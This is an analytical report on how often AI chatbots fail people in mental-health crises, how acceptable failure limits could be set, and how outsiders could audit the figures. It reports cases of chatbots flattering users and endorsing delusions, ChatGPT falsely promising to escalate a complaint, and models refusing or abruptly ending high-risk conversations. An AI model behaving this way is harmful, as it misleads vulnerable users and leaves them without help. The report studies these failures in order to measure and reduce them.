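In August, OpenAI tested a new model with simulated users and found three times as many failures on self-harm, but live experiments showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have tried to provoke failures in ways that real people rarely do. Or the live experiments may have missed an increase, since self-harm conversations are rare and OpenAI has to detect them before it can judge the responses.

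The closest thing to a live failure rate is a forecast that OpenAI published in July. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final response in past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.02% of responses would break its mental health rules, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. The conversations came from ordinary traffic, so hard cases were not over-represented. However, OpenAI left out conversations with images and those from users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models. Because only the final response was replaced, the forecast also can't show whether the new model would have made the earlier part of the conversation go better or worse.

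The 0.02% is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and code. Dividing it by the share of messages that show a crisis would give a failure rate for people in crisis. OpenAI's 2025 figure for psychosis or mania was 0.01% of messages, which gives an impossible failure rate of 200%, or 100% with the most favourable rounding. So the mental health rules must cover many conversations that are not about psychosis or mania, or the automatic labels must include many false alarms, or the share of messages showing psychosis or mania must have grown since 2025. If ChatGPT now receives about 4.3 billion messages a day and the 0.02% rate holds for all of them, about 860,000 responses a day break the rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those go to people in crisis.

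## What failure rate would be acceptable

So many people in crisis use chatbots that even a failure rate that sounds tiny can mean thousands of bad responses a day. The basic calculation is

> expected failures = crisis conversations × failure rate

Suppose there are 500,000 crisis conversations a day, a round number near the central estimate of people showing signs of a crisis to ChatGPT. A failure rate of 1% would then mean 5,000 failures a day, and 0.1% would mean 500. Averaging fewer than one failure a day would require a rate below 2 in a million.

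The risk to one person grows with use. If every conversation has the same independent risk f of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 1% per conversation, someone who has twenty crisis conversations has an 18% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 0.05% per conversation.

In practice, one person's conversations are not independent, because some people repeatedly behave in ways that chatbots handle badly. For example, a teenager who declines help from other people today will probably decline it again tomorrow. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) compared matched conversations across 18 chatbots and found that when a teenager declined such help, the chatbots failed to address the teenager's reliance on AI 17.6 percentage points more often. Instructions written for teenage users cut that increase to 1.6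 points.

Suppose a tenth of people face a 10% risk of failure in every conversation and everyone else faces none. The average risk is 1%, but after twenty conversations only about 9% of people have had a failure, compared with 18% if everyone faced a 1% risk. People who have had a failure have had 2.3 on average, instead of 1.1. The same average rate can therefore mean a small risk for everyone or a large one for a few people, who may be the most isolated.

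### Separate limits for grave and minor failures

A 1% limit would be far too lax for responses that encourage suicide and probably too strict for responses that leave out a phone number. The limits below are invented to show how a company could set one for each grade of failure. They again assume 500,000 crisis conversations a day.

| Grade | Example | Limit | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
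| Grave | Encourages suicide, or urges someone to act on a delusion | 1 in a million | One every two days |
| Serious | Misses a clear statement of suicidal intent, or agrees with a delusion | 1 in 1,000 | 500 a day |
| Minor | Responds with concern but gives no helpline | 5% | 25,000 a day |

Together, these limits allow an overall failure rate of 5.1%, with nearly all the failures minor. If grave failures became a hundred times as common, there would be 50 a day, but anyone watching only the overall rate would miss the change, because that rate would rise only from 5.10% to 5.11%.

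Weighting the grades and adding them up only partly fixes this. If a grave failure counts 10,000 times as much as a minor one, a company that cut minor failures from 5% to 4% could let grave failures double and still report the same score. Setting a separate limit for each grade prevents a company from offsetting grave failures with minor improvements.

The measured failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the users' messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for connecting the person to help. But when the researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, only 5.5% offered no route to human help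 at all. If only those count as failures, the rate falls to about 2%.

One reply can also fit two grades. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Grok 4.3 gave a simulated teenage girl two crisis lines and validated her suicidal thoughts in the same reply. The grade should reflect the worst part of a reply, because otherwise including a crisis line could offset almost any harmful content.

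Limits may also need to be stricter for people in the most danger. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) analyzed 157,054 conversation turns with four models and found that the models performed adequately in moderate scenarios but collapsed in the most extreme ones. Rein and colleagues tested newer models and found no such collapse, but performance didn't improve with urgency either. Scores averaged 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm or suicide and 71.9% when the user was already acting. An average over all crisis conversations could hide poor performance in the most urgent ones, because these are presumably a minority.

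### No tolerance for grave failures

The limits in the table are arbitrary, and people disagree about what real ones should be based on. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study of a safety test called VERA-MH, argues that the medical principle "first, do no harm" must take priority before chatbots can deliver their benefits at scale. Applied strictly, that principle would allow no grave failures.

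No developer can promise zero failures. A chatbot's replies are partly random and depend on context, so nobody can guarantee in advance how it will behave in a new situation, as Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. A limit of zero would rule out every chatbot that discusses suicide, including one that helped nearly everyone, and would favour chatbots that refuse to discuss it.

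Zero tolerance works better as a rule for responding to grave failures. A company could commit to investigating every such failure it finds, and to withdrawing a model if it cannot prevent a recurrence. It would be absurd to make the same commitment for 25,000 failures a day to give a phone number.

### At least as good as a trained human

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that some people ask why a human needs professional certification to practise therapy when a chatbot does not. If the two do the same job, it seems fair to hold them to the same standard, but that standard depends on which human the chatbot is compared with. One participant in their consultation suggested comparing chatbots to "gatekeepers", members of the public who learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. This standard would be much lower than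 the one for psychiatrists.

Chatbots are much more available than helplines. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that the 988 crisis line answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, with rates from 57% to 100% across states. The line received 460,264 calls that month, so roughly 1,500 a day went unanswered, though some callers will have changed their minds and hung up. Over the three years to that month, monthly answer rates ranged from about 82% to 100% for texts and from 70% to 99% for online chats. In the worst month, people who texted waited more than 12 minutes on average.

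The best evidence on the quality of crisis lines dates from 2003 and 2004, when researchers silently listened to 1,431 calls to US lines. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that the helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts, and that 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards, for example because the helper lacked empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill themselves. In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

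Four calls in 1,431 is 0.28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 0.7%. A chatbot with the same rate would encourage suicide about 1,400 times in 500,000 conversations, so matching these helplines would be far too low a standard for grave failures. Recent chatbots probably do better, since Transluce found that they almost never endorsed suicide, but its tests included too few conversations per model to prove that any particular model does.

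Helplines have probably improved since then. The US network's standards for assessing suicide risk, which Joiner (2007) describes, followed that monitoring. Hoffberg and colleagues also describe a 2014 study of 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines. Helpers at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* reports a survey of counsellors at a telephone service that did not require such questions. Of those counsellors, 26% said they never asked specifically about suicide risk or asked only if the caller raised it.

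It is less clear whether helplines prevent suicide. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. Hoffberg and colleagues judged the evidence weak overall. Many of the studies they reviewed excluded the callers at highest risk, and most had no comparison group to show how callers would have felt without the call.

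NCISH's *Provisional patient suicide data (2012-2025)* (2026), from the UK's national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients, reports that clinicians had viewed short-term risk as low or absent in 81% of the patients who died by suicide. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 83% for those whose main diagnosis was an anxiety disorder. These figures cover only patients who died, so they don't show how often clinicians were right about everyone else.

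*Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians missed 69% of the people who later harmed themselves and correctly classified 85% of those who did not. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, another meta-analysis, prediction algorithms also missed many cases, classifying as low risk more than half of the people who later self-harmed or died by suicide.

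The helpline studies are a better comparison for deciding how many crises a chatbot may miss than the clinicians' 69% miss rate, because they measure how a helper responds to the person on the line. The clinicians were predicting what patients would do weeks or months later, and *Suicide risk assessment*, a review of that research, concludes that such predictions are not accurate enough to be useful for individual patients. A chatbot whose user has just described a suicide plan only has to recognise what the user wrote.

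A direct comparison would give humans and chatbots the same conversations, with neither seeing the marking scheme. *DistressBench* comes close to this. Clinicians' model answers met 98.7% of the weighted criteria, compared with 88.4% for the best chatbot and 71.4% for the median one. But the clinicians could see the criteria and usually edited an AI model's draft. Rein and colleagues themselves say this is not a human baseline.

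### Better than what the person would otherwise have had

Many people have no good therapist to turn to instead of a chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* notes that early randomised trials of AI therapy chatbots found significant reductions in symptoms, and argues for continuous, independent oversight that limits harm while preserving these benefits. On this view, a chatbot with a noticeable failure rate can still be worth having if most of its users would otherwise have nobody to talk to.

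The argument depends on how many of them would really have had nobody. Let c be the average benefit of talking to the chatbot, including its failures, h the average benefit of talking to a person, and q the share of users who would have reached a person if the chatbot had not existed. The chatbot does more good than harm if

> c > q × h

If talking to a person helps twice as much as talking to a chatbot, the chatbot is worthwhile only when fewer than half of its users would otherwise have reached a person. Nobody has measured that share for people in acute crisis. Among the adults Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 16.3% had AI as their only support. The others had some other support, but perhaps not when they needed it. We also can't tell from the trials how much chatbots help people in crisis, because the trials tested therapy chatbots and most people in crisis use general-purpose ones.

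Net benefit is also too low a standard. A chatbot that prevented 100 suicides and contributed to ten would meet it, even if a simple change could have prevented nine of the ten. The people it harms are different from the people it helps, and few of those harmed would have agreed to bear that harm for the others' benefit.

### As safe as practicable

British industrial safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. EU rules for medical devices have a similar requirement. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a US Food and Drug Administration committee is considering how to oversee mental health tools that use generative AI, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as healthcare.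 A general-purpose chatbot may escape such rules because its maker does not sell it for treatment, even though people in crisis use it for that.

This standard sets no number, so a company could define "practicable" as whatever it already does. Comparing companies makes that harder to defend. In *DistressBench*, the best model met 74.6% of the criteria for calming the person down, and the median model met 46.0%. If one company's product can reach the higher score, others will find it hard to argue that doing so is impracticable. However, the model that scored best overall also wrote the longest replies, which gave it more chances to meet each criterion, and a person in distress may not want a 750-word reply.

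The choice of standard can depend on the decision. Net benefit is a sensible test of whether a chatbot should discuss suicide at all, but not of how many failures to allow. For missed signs and poor referrals, it is reasonable to require a chatbot to do at least as well as a well-run helpline. For grave failures, matching the human record is too lenient a standard, so the limit should start at the lowest failure rate that any deployed chatbot achieves and tighten as chatbots improve.

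### The cost of overreacting

A company can miss fewer crises by responding to weaker signs, but it will also raise more false alarms. Suppose the 500,000 crisis conversations are 0.15% of the total, which is then about 333 million a day. The table shows a hypothetical classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
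| High | 60% | 99.99% | 200,000 | 33,000 |
| Medium | 80% | 99.9% | 100,000 | 333,000 |
| Low | 95% | 99% | 25,000 | 3.3 million |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds three false alarms for each extra crisis caught, and lowering it from medium to low adds 40. Real data follow the same pattern. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* used health records to predict suicidal behaviour among about 7,600 people with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom showed it. Lowering the threshold from its strictest setting caught 11 more of the 52, with 27 more false alarms for each extra person caught. The last step caught 14 more, with 172 more false alarms for each.

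Standards from clinics don't transfer to traffic on this scale. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* found no consensus on how accurate a suicide risk assessment should be, so it set a minimum of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity, on the grounds that missing more than one in five people would be unacceptable. In a clinic, a false alarm might mean a longer interview. With 333 million conversations a day, 50% specificity would produce about 166 million false alarms.

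The best threshold depends on what the chatbot does when it flags a user. A banner with a helpline number takes a second or two of attention from a user who doesn't need it. A gentle question about whether they are thinking of suicide is little more trouble, and the answer can separate many false alarms from real crises. Chatbots can therefore respond to weak signs of crisis if their first response is mild.

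Ending the conversation carries a much greater risk, because cutting someone off in a crisis may itself harm them, as Saltz and Leibowicz argue. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes chatbots that abruptly stopped high-risk conversations and left users feeling abandoned. Some models withdraw more gradually. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), which drew on 43 therapists and trainees, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b did the opposite of good clinical practice, becoming less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk.

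Filters can also block replies to the wrong users. One model in *DistressBench* returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. It did so in 34.2% of those where the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have counted all of these missing replies as safe.

Sending the police has the most serious consequences. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) explains that emergency dispatch usually means sending police, firefighters or an ambulance crew, and that involuntary hospital stays usually last at least 72 hours. At the medium threshold, automatic dispatch would send responders to 333,000 people a day who were not in crisis. Even human helpers use emergency dispatch sparingly. According to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), eight US crisis centres started an emergency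 rescue in only 37.9% of cases where the caller had just taken some action to end their life. In some of the remaining cases, not starting a rescue may have been a mistake, and in others the caller may have agreed to get help another way.

Saltz and Leibowicz write that, as far as they know, no AI company reports users to the police for self-harm. They also note that fear of involuntary hospitalisation already stops some people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. If a new reporting policy led a fifth of people in crisis to stop telling a chatbot about it, 100,000 conversations a day would no longer show a crisis. The classifier misses the same number at the medium threshold, but the conversations without disclosure would not count as failures. The measured failure rate could even fall if the people who stopped disclosing were the ones the chatbot had handled worst.

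### When failures happen together

At a failure rate of 1%, 500,000 independent conversations would produce between about 4,860 and 5,140 failures on 95% of days. The number can be much higher on a bad day because every user of a model depends on the same software. A bad update reaches all of them at once, whereas a careless helpline counsellor harms only their own callers.

OpenAI released such an update on 25 April 2025. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what happened, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on some users. They preferred one version and returned to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version seemed too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released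 it anyway. Engineers later concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the new version of ChatGPT endorsed harmful and delusional statements. When a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it praised them for speaking their truth. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update after four days and acknowledged that it had no pre-release test for excessive agreement. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so this failure is hard to excuse by the practicability standard.

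OpenAI returned to the previous version, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that version too sycophantic as well. OpenAI did not replace it with a less agreeable default model until August. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not limited to the four days in April, and they don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. No one can calculate a failure rate for those days, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

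A yearly average can hide a short period of frequent failures. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of crisis conversations on 361 days of the year and in 10% on the other four. With 500,000 crisis conversations a day, it would fail 200,000 times on those four days and about 180,000 times during the rest of the year, but the yearly average would be only 0.21%. Limits should therefore apply to each model version and each day or week, with a rule for withdrawing an update that exceeds them.

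Failures also cluster within a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' behaviour grew more concerning as simulated conversations went on, most steeply when the user showed signs of psychosis or mania. When they replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five more turns. So one bad reply makes another more likely, and catching it early can prevent several more.

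Adding a second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses:

> share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

In the audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, the safety classifier missed about 15% of cases, assuming everything it flagged was a real case. The chatbot gave no crisis resources in 3.75% of those it missed. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.56%, the share of all cases that the classifier missed and the chatbot gave no crisis resources.

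That calculation is valid because the 3.75% comes from the cases that the classifier missed. To measure how well two safeguards work together, a company has to test the second on the cases that the first missed. Using the chatbot's failure rate across all crisis conversations could make the combined failure rate look too low. Suppose Ash failed in only 0.5% of the cases that the classifier caught, because those were more obvious. Its overall failure rate would then be about 1%, and multiplying that by 15% would give 0.15%, roughly a quarter of the true figure.

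### How much evidence a limit requires

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires reviewing about 300,000 crisis conversations and finding no failures. At five minutes each, that would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of work.

| Limit to support | Crisis conversations reviewed, with no failures | Review time at five minutes each |
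|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

If reviewers find one failure, they need to check about 474,000 conversations instead of 300,000. A chatbot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would get through 300,000 conversations without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a chatbot would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

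These numbers hold only if the conversations are independent and reviewers notice every failure. If reviewers overlook a fifth of failures, they need 375,000 conversations instead of 300,000. The result also applies only to the version of the chatbot that produced the conversations, so reviewers would have to start again after a major update.

A large company with 500,000 crisis conversations a day would have enough material within a day, though it would first have to find those conversations, including the ones its classifier misses. An automated judge could do most of the reading. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 acceptable conversations, clinicians would have to check only about 300 of the 300,000. But the company would also need to know how many grave failures the judge missed, and grave failures are so rare that it would have few real examples to test the judge on.

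A company could realistically prove that it meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 for serious failures, and could repeat the check after every major update. Random sampling is close to useless for checking a limit of 1 in a million on grave failures, because a chatbot that failed twice as often as allowed would probably have no such failures in 300,000 reviewed conversations. Companies would have to look for grave failures where they are most likely, such as in long conversations, complaints from users and families, and tests with deliberately difficult cases. Those searches can show that a chatbot exceeds the limit but not that it meets it.

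## How the figures are reported and how outsiders could check them

In October 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published estimates of how many of its users were in crisis, and it is not required to do so again. From 2027, California will require companies that run companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but that number measures neither how many users are in crisis nor how often chatbots fail them. An independent audit could measure both, and reading the conversations would take about four clinician-years.

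### How companies began to count

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It already had tools that could have helped. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes reviewing more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that he had found critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him.

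When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which Adler lists among several false promises. People who complain to the chatbot may therefore think they have told the company when they haven't, so a count of complaints would miss them.

Lawsuits and press coverage pushed companies to do more. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress after a 16-year-old Californian died by suicide and the teenager's parents sued the company. OpenAI published the October figures a few weeks later. Also in October, Adler called in a *New York Times* essay for OpenAI to publish its mental health measurements regularly, perhaps every quarter. If OpenAI had published quarterly, it would have released four more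 sets of figures by now, and outsiders could see whether the share of users in crisis had changed as ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion weekly users.

### OpenAI's first report on teenagers

OpenAI's October 2026 report on teenagers could have started such a series. The company released the figures alongside *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post announcing a college application planner, flashcards and a council of teenagers to advise on AI. The figures that Geo News carried from Reuters cover time spent, break reminders and schoolwork. They do not include how many teenagers showed signs of a crisis, how many alerts were sent to parents or how many alerts should have been sent but were not.

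Even the figures on time are hard to interpret. An average of 15 minutes can include a small group of very heavy users. Under 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. If that is a daily figure, they could account for 3.6 minutes of the average (2% of 180 minutes), or about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT.

OpenAI's figures may also overstate the effect of its break reminders, because many of the conversations that ended soon after a reminder would probably have ended anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to withhold the reminders from a random group of teenagers and compare them with the rest.

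In an earlier article on ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute listed what OpenAI had not disclosed about its safeguards, including how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, how often the system fails to send one, and how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. OpenAI could answer the first two from its own records without anyone reading a conversation. The other two require checking the system's decisions against the facts, which is much more work. OpenAI has promised to include tests for under-18s in the documents it publishes with new models, but tests before release can't show how often alerts fail in real use.

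### People who read the conversations

Some people at OpenAI already read users' conversations, for several purposes. In the summer of 2025 the company revealed that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. Al-Sibai explains in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that OpenAI may report the user to the police if a reviewer finds the threat serious enough. OpenAI does not use this process for self-harm.

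The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

If 630,000 people a day show signs of a crisis and each case takes five minutes to read, reviewing every case in time to help would take 52,500 hours a day. That is full-time work for about 7,500 people, more than many national helplines have, even before counting false alarms. Measuring how common crises are is far easier, because reviewers need only a random sample and don't have to read it quickly.

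*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. So OpenAI already accepts that strangers will read some private conversations. None of these accounts describes anyone checking a random sample of chats to find out how many crises the company's detection systems miss.

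### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the main reporting law. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts some products, such as customer service bots. A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, though OpenAI could dispute that.

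As enacted in 2025, the law requires an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning on 1 July 2027. The report must contain:

- the number of times in the previous calendar year that the company referred a user to a crisis service;
- its procedures for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation;
- its procedures for preventing the chatbot from responding with content about suicidal ideation or actions.

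The office must publish data from the reports on its website. The law also requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but not to report the results. It limits the report to the items above, so a company that wanted to disclose the number of crises or missed referrals would have to do so elsewhere. The law doesn't cover psychosis or mania.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services, but it doesn't require an annual count. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Mills Rodrigo reports that Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that make chatbots disclose that they are AI, with tighter rules for users who may be minors. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee banned AI systems designed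 for mental health treatment, but those bans don't cover general-purpose chatbots, which most people in crisis use.

Investigators can demand figures that companies don't publish. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. In June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Such investigations could uncover internal crisis counts and error rates. But investigators look for violations of the law and may settle without publishing what they found, so investigations are a poor substitute for regular reporting.

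### Why a count of referrals misleads

The number that California will collect combines several things:

> referrals = crisis conversations × share that get a referral × referrals in each + referrals to people not in crisis

Two invented companies could report the same total with very different records. Suppose each gives at most one referral per conversation.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
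| Crisis conversations | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Crisis conversations with a referral | 60,000 | 49,000 |
| Referrals to people not in crisis | 40,000 | 51,000 |
| **Referrals reported to the state** | **100,000** | **100,000** |
| Crisis conversations without a referral | 40,000 | 1,000 |

Company A has twice as many crises and misses 40 times as many, but the state's website would show no difference between them.

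A rise from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret. More people may be using the chatbot or be in crisis, the company may have started responding to weaker signs, or a redesigned app may show the same banner five times in a conversation instead of once. A company could also raise its referral count to look diligent, by showing a helpline number to everyone who mentions feeling tired, or lower it to avoid looking dangerous, by referring fewer people. A referral also doesn't show that the rest of the reply was safe.

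The count would become useful if companies also reported how many conversations received a referral, how many people had those conversations, and how often clinicians reading a random sample found a crisis with no referral. Outsiders, or at least people who didn't build the detector, should do that clinical review.

### The access outsiders have now

Transluce has obtained the most access so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access for its simulated tests, so that it could compare their consumer apps with their developer interfaces. Of the three, only OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health.

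Transluce has published a template of the legal agreements it signed with the three companies, which other evaluators can use when they negotiate. To help readers judge how far to trust the results, it has also disclosed the conditions of the work that could affect its independence, access or transparency. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But Transluce still depended on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own users' chats and passed on patterns, so Transluce could not take its own sample or reread a conversation to check the companies' label. Companies can also decline to renew such access.

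Anthropic has run a pilot that comes closer to letting outsiders count for themselves. Outside partners can query aggregated data about conversations with Claude, and Anthropic reviews the outputs before release. A partner could ask how the share of conversations about sleep changes over a year. Aggregation protects users well, but a clinician would need to read individual conversations to find the classifier's mistakes. The review may be a reasonable privacy check, but it also lets the company see an embarrassing result before the public does. A published log of every query and refusal would show whether the company ever used the review to suppress such a result.

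Outsiders can bypass the companies by asking users for their chats. Mills Rodrigo describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 accounts of people whose conversations with chatbots led them into delusion. It holds the largest collection of such chat logs outside the companies. Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues have analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, or about 21,000 per person, so these were very heavy users.

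A collection like this can't show how common crises are, because people submit their chats only after something has gone wrong, but it could be used to test a company's detector. If 450 people known to have been in crisis agreed, an auditor could run the detector on their chats and see how many it flagged. If it flagged 80%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 84%. The detector's sensitivity across all crises is probably lower, since cases severe enough for someone to report are easier to detect.

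### A workable audit

A better audit would sample real traffic by *user-day*, which is everything one person typed to the chatbot on one day, with the replies. Auditors could then estimate the share of daily users who show a crisis without guessing how many days a week a person shows signs. The numbers below assume that 0.1% of user-days show an acute psychiatric crisis, close to the central estimate for ChatGPT (630,000 people out of roughly 600 million daily users). They also assume a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

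The definitions should be settled before anyone draws a sample. McBain and colleagues propose three tiers, each with its own standard for the chatbot. In crisis or high-risk conversations, it should detect the risk reliably and have a way to escalate. In conversations framed in clinical terms, it should give accurate, appropriate answers and sensible referrals. For broader emotional conversations, the standard may need to cover dependence on the chatbot and whether replies suit the user's age. Figures for the top tier should show suicidal planning or intent, psychosis and mania separately, along with the overlap between them. The auditor should publish the rules for handling fiction, jokes and worries about a friend, and the company shouldn't be able to change them later.

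The company would list every user-day (one user's conversations on one day) from four randomly chosen weeks of the past quarter, replacing names with codes and marking those its classifier flagged. Once the list is final, the auditor would draw a random sample from it. If the company chose the conversations itself, it could leave out the difficult ones without anyone outside knowing.

Under these assumptions, the classifier flags about 0.18% of user-days, and roughly 45% of the flags are correct. An auditor could measure that share of correct flags to within two percentage points by reading 3,000 flagged user-days. The auditor also needs to read about 40,000 unflagged user-days, which would contain around eight missed crises.

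**3. The clinicians would work blind.** Two clinicians would read each user-day independently, without knowing whether the classifier had flagged it or which version of the model had replied. A third would settle disagreements without seeing the first two clinicians' labels, as in the study by McBain and colleagues. They should judge the user's state from the user's messages before grading the chatbot's replies, because a bad reply could make an ambiguous message look more like a crisis than it was. Since only about 3% of the sample would show a crisis, tired readers may start to skim. The auditor could add known cases to measure how many they miss.

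**4. The auditor should publish the error rates and intervals.** If the unflagged sample contained eight missed crises, the estimated total would be 0.10% of user-days, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09% to 0.12%. For 600 million daily users, that interval is 530,000 to 720,000 people. The range that outsiders can calculate today, 100,000 to 1.4 million, is seven times as wide. The interval covers only sampling error, so the auditor should also publish how often the clinicians disagreed and what the total would be under stricter and looser readings of the rules.

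**5. The auditor should report results by language and age.** Crisis is probably about three times as common among teenagers, so the auditor needs to review fewer of their unflagged user-days to find the same number of missed cases. But it is hard to know who is a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company places people in the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult would appear in the adult results, so the auditor should also report how accurate the age estimates are. A full sample in every language would cost too much, but the auditor could study one or two languages in depth each quarter and take a smaller sample in the rest.

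**6. The auditor repeats the grading after each model update.** The share of users in crisis probably changes slowly, so a quarterly estimate is enough, but the chatbot's replies can change overnight. If an update raised the share of crises in which the chatbot responds badly from 5% to 10%, an auditor who graded about 430 confirmed crises from before the update and 430 from after it would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, the auditor would need about 2,200 from each version.

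| Purpose | User-days read | What the reading would show |
|---|---|---|
| Check the flags | 3,000 flagged | Share of flags that are right, to within 2 points |
| Find missed crises | 40,000 unflagged | Sensitivity, somewhere between 67% and 90% |
| Teenagers | 3,000 flagged and 13,000 unflagged | Similar precision, if crisis is three times as common |
| A smaller sample in one language | 1,000 flagged and 6,000 unflagged | Share of flags that are right, to within 3 points; missed crises at most 0.05% if the clinicians find none |
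| Model update | 1,000 flagged from each version | A doubling of bad responses from 5% to 10% |

The first two rows are the core of the audit. If two readers each spent five minutes on every user-day, these rows would take about 7,200 hours. The same reading would also give good estimates for the two milder tiers, which are common enough for a sample of this size. If 2% of user-days contained a broad emotional conversation, the audit would estimate that share to within about 0.14 percentage points.

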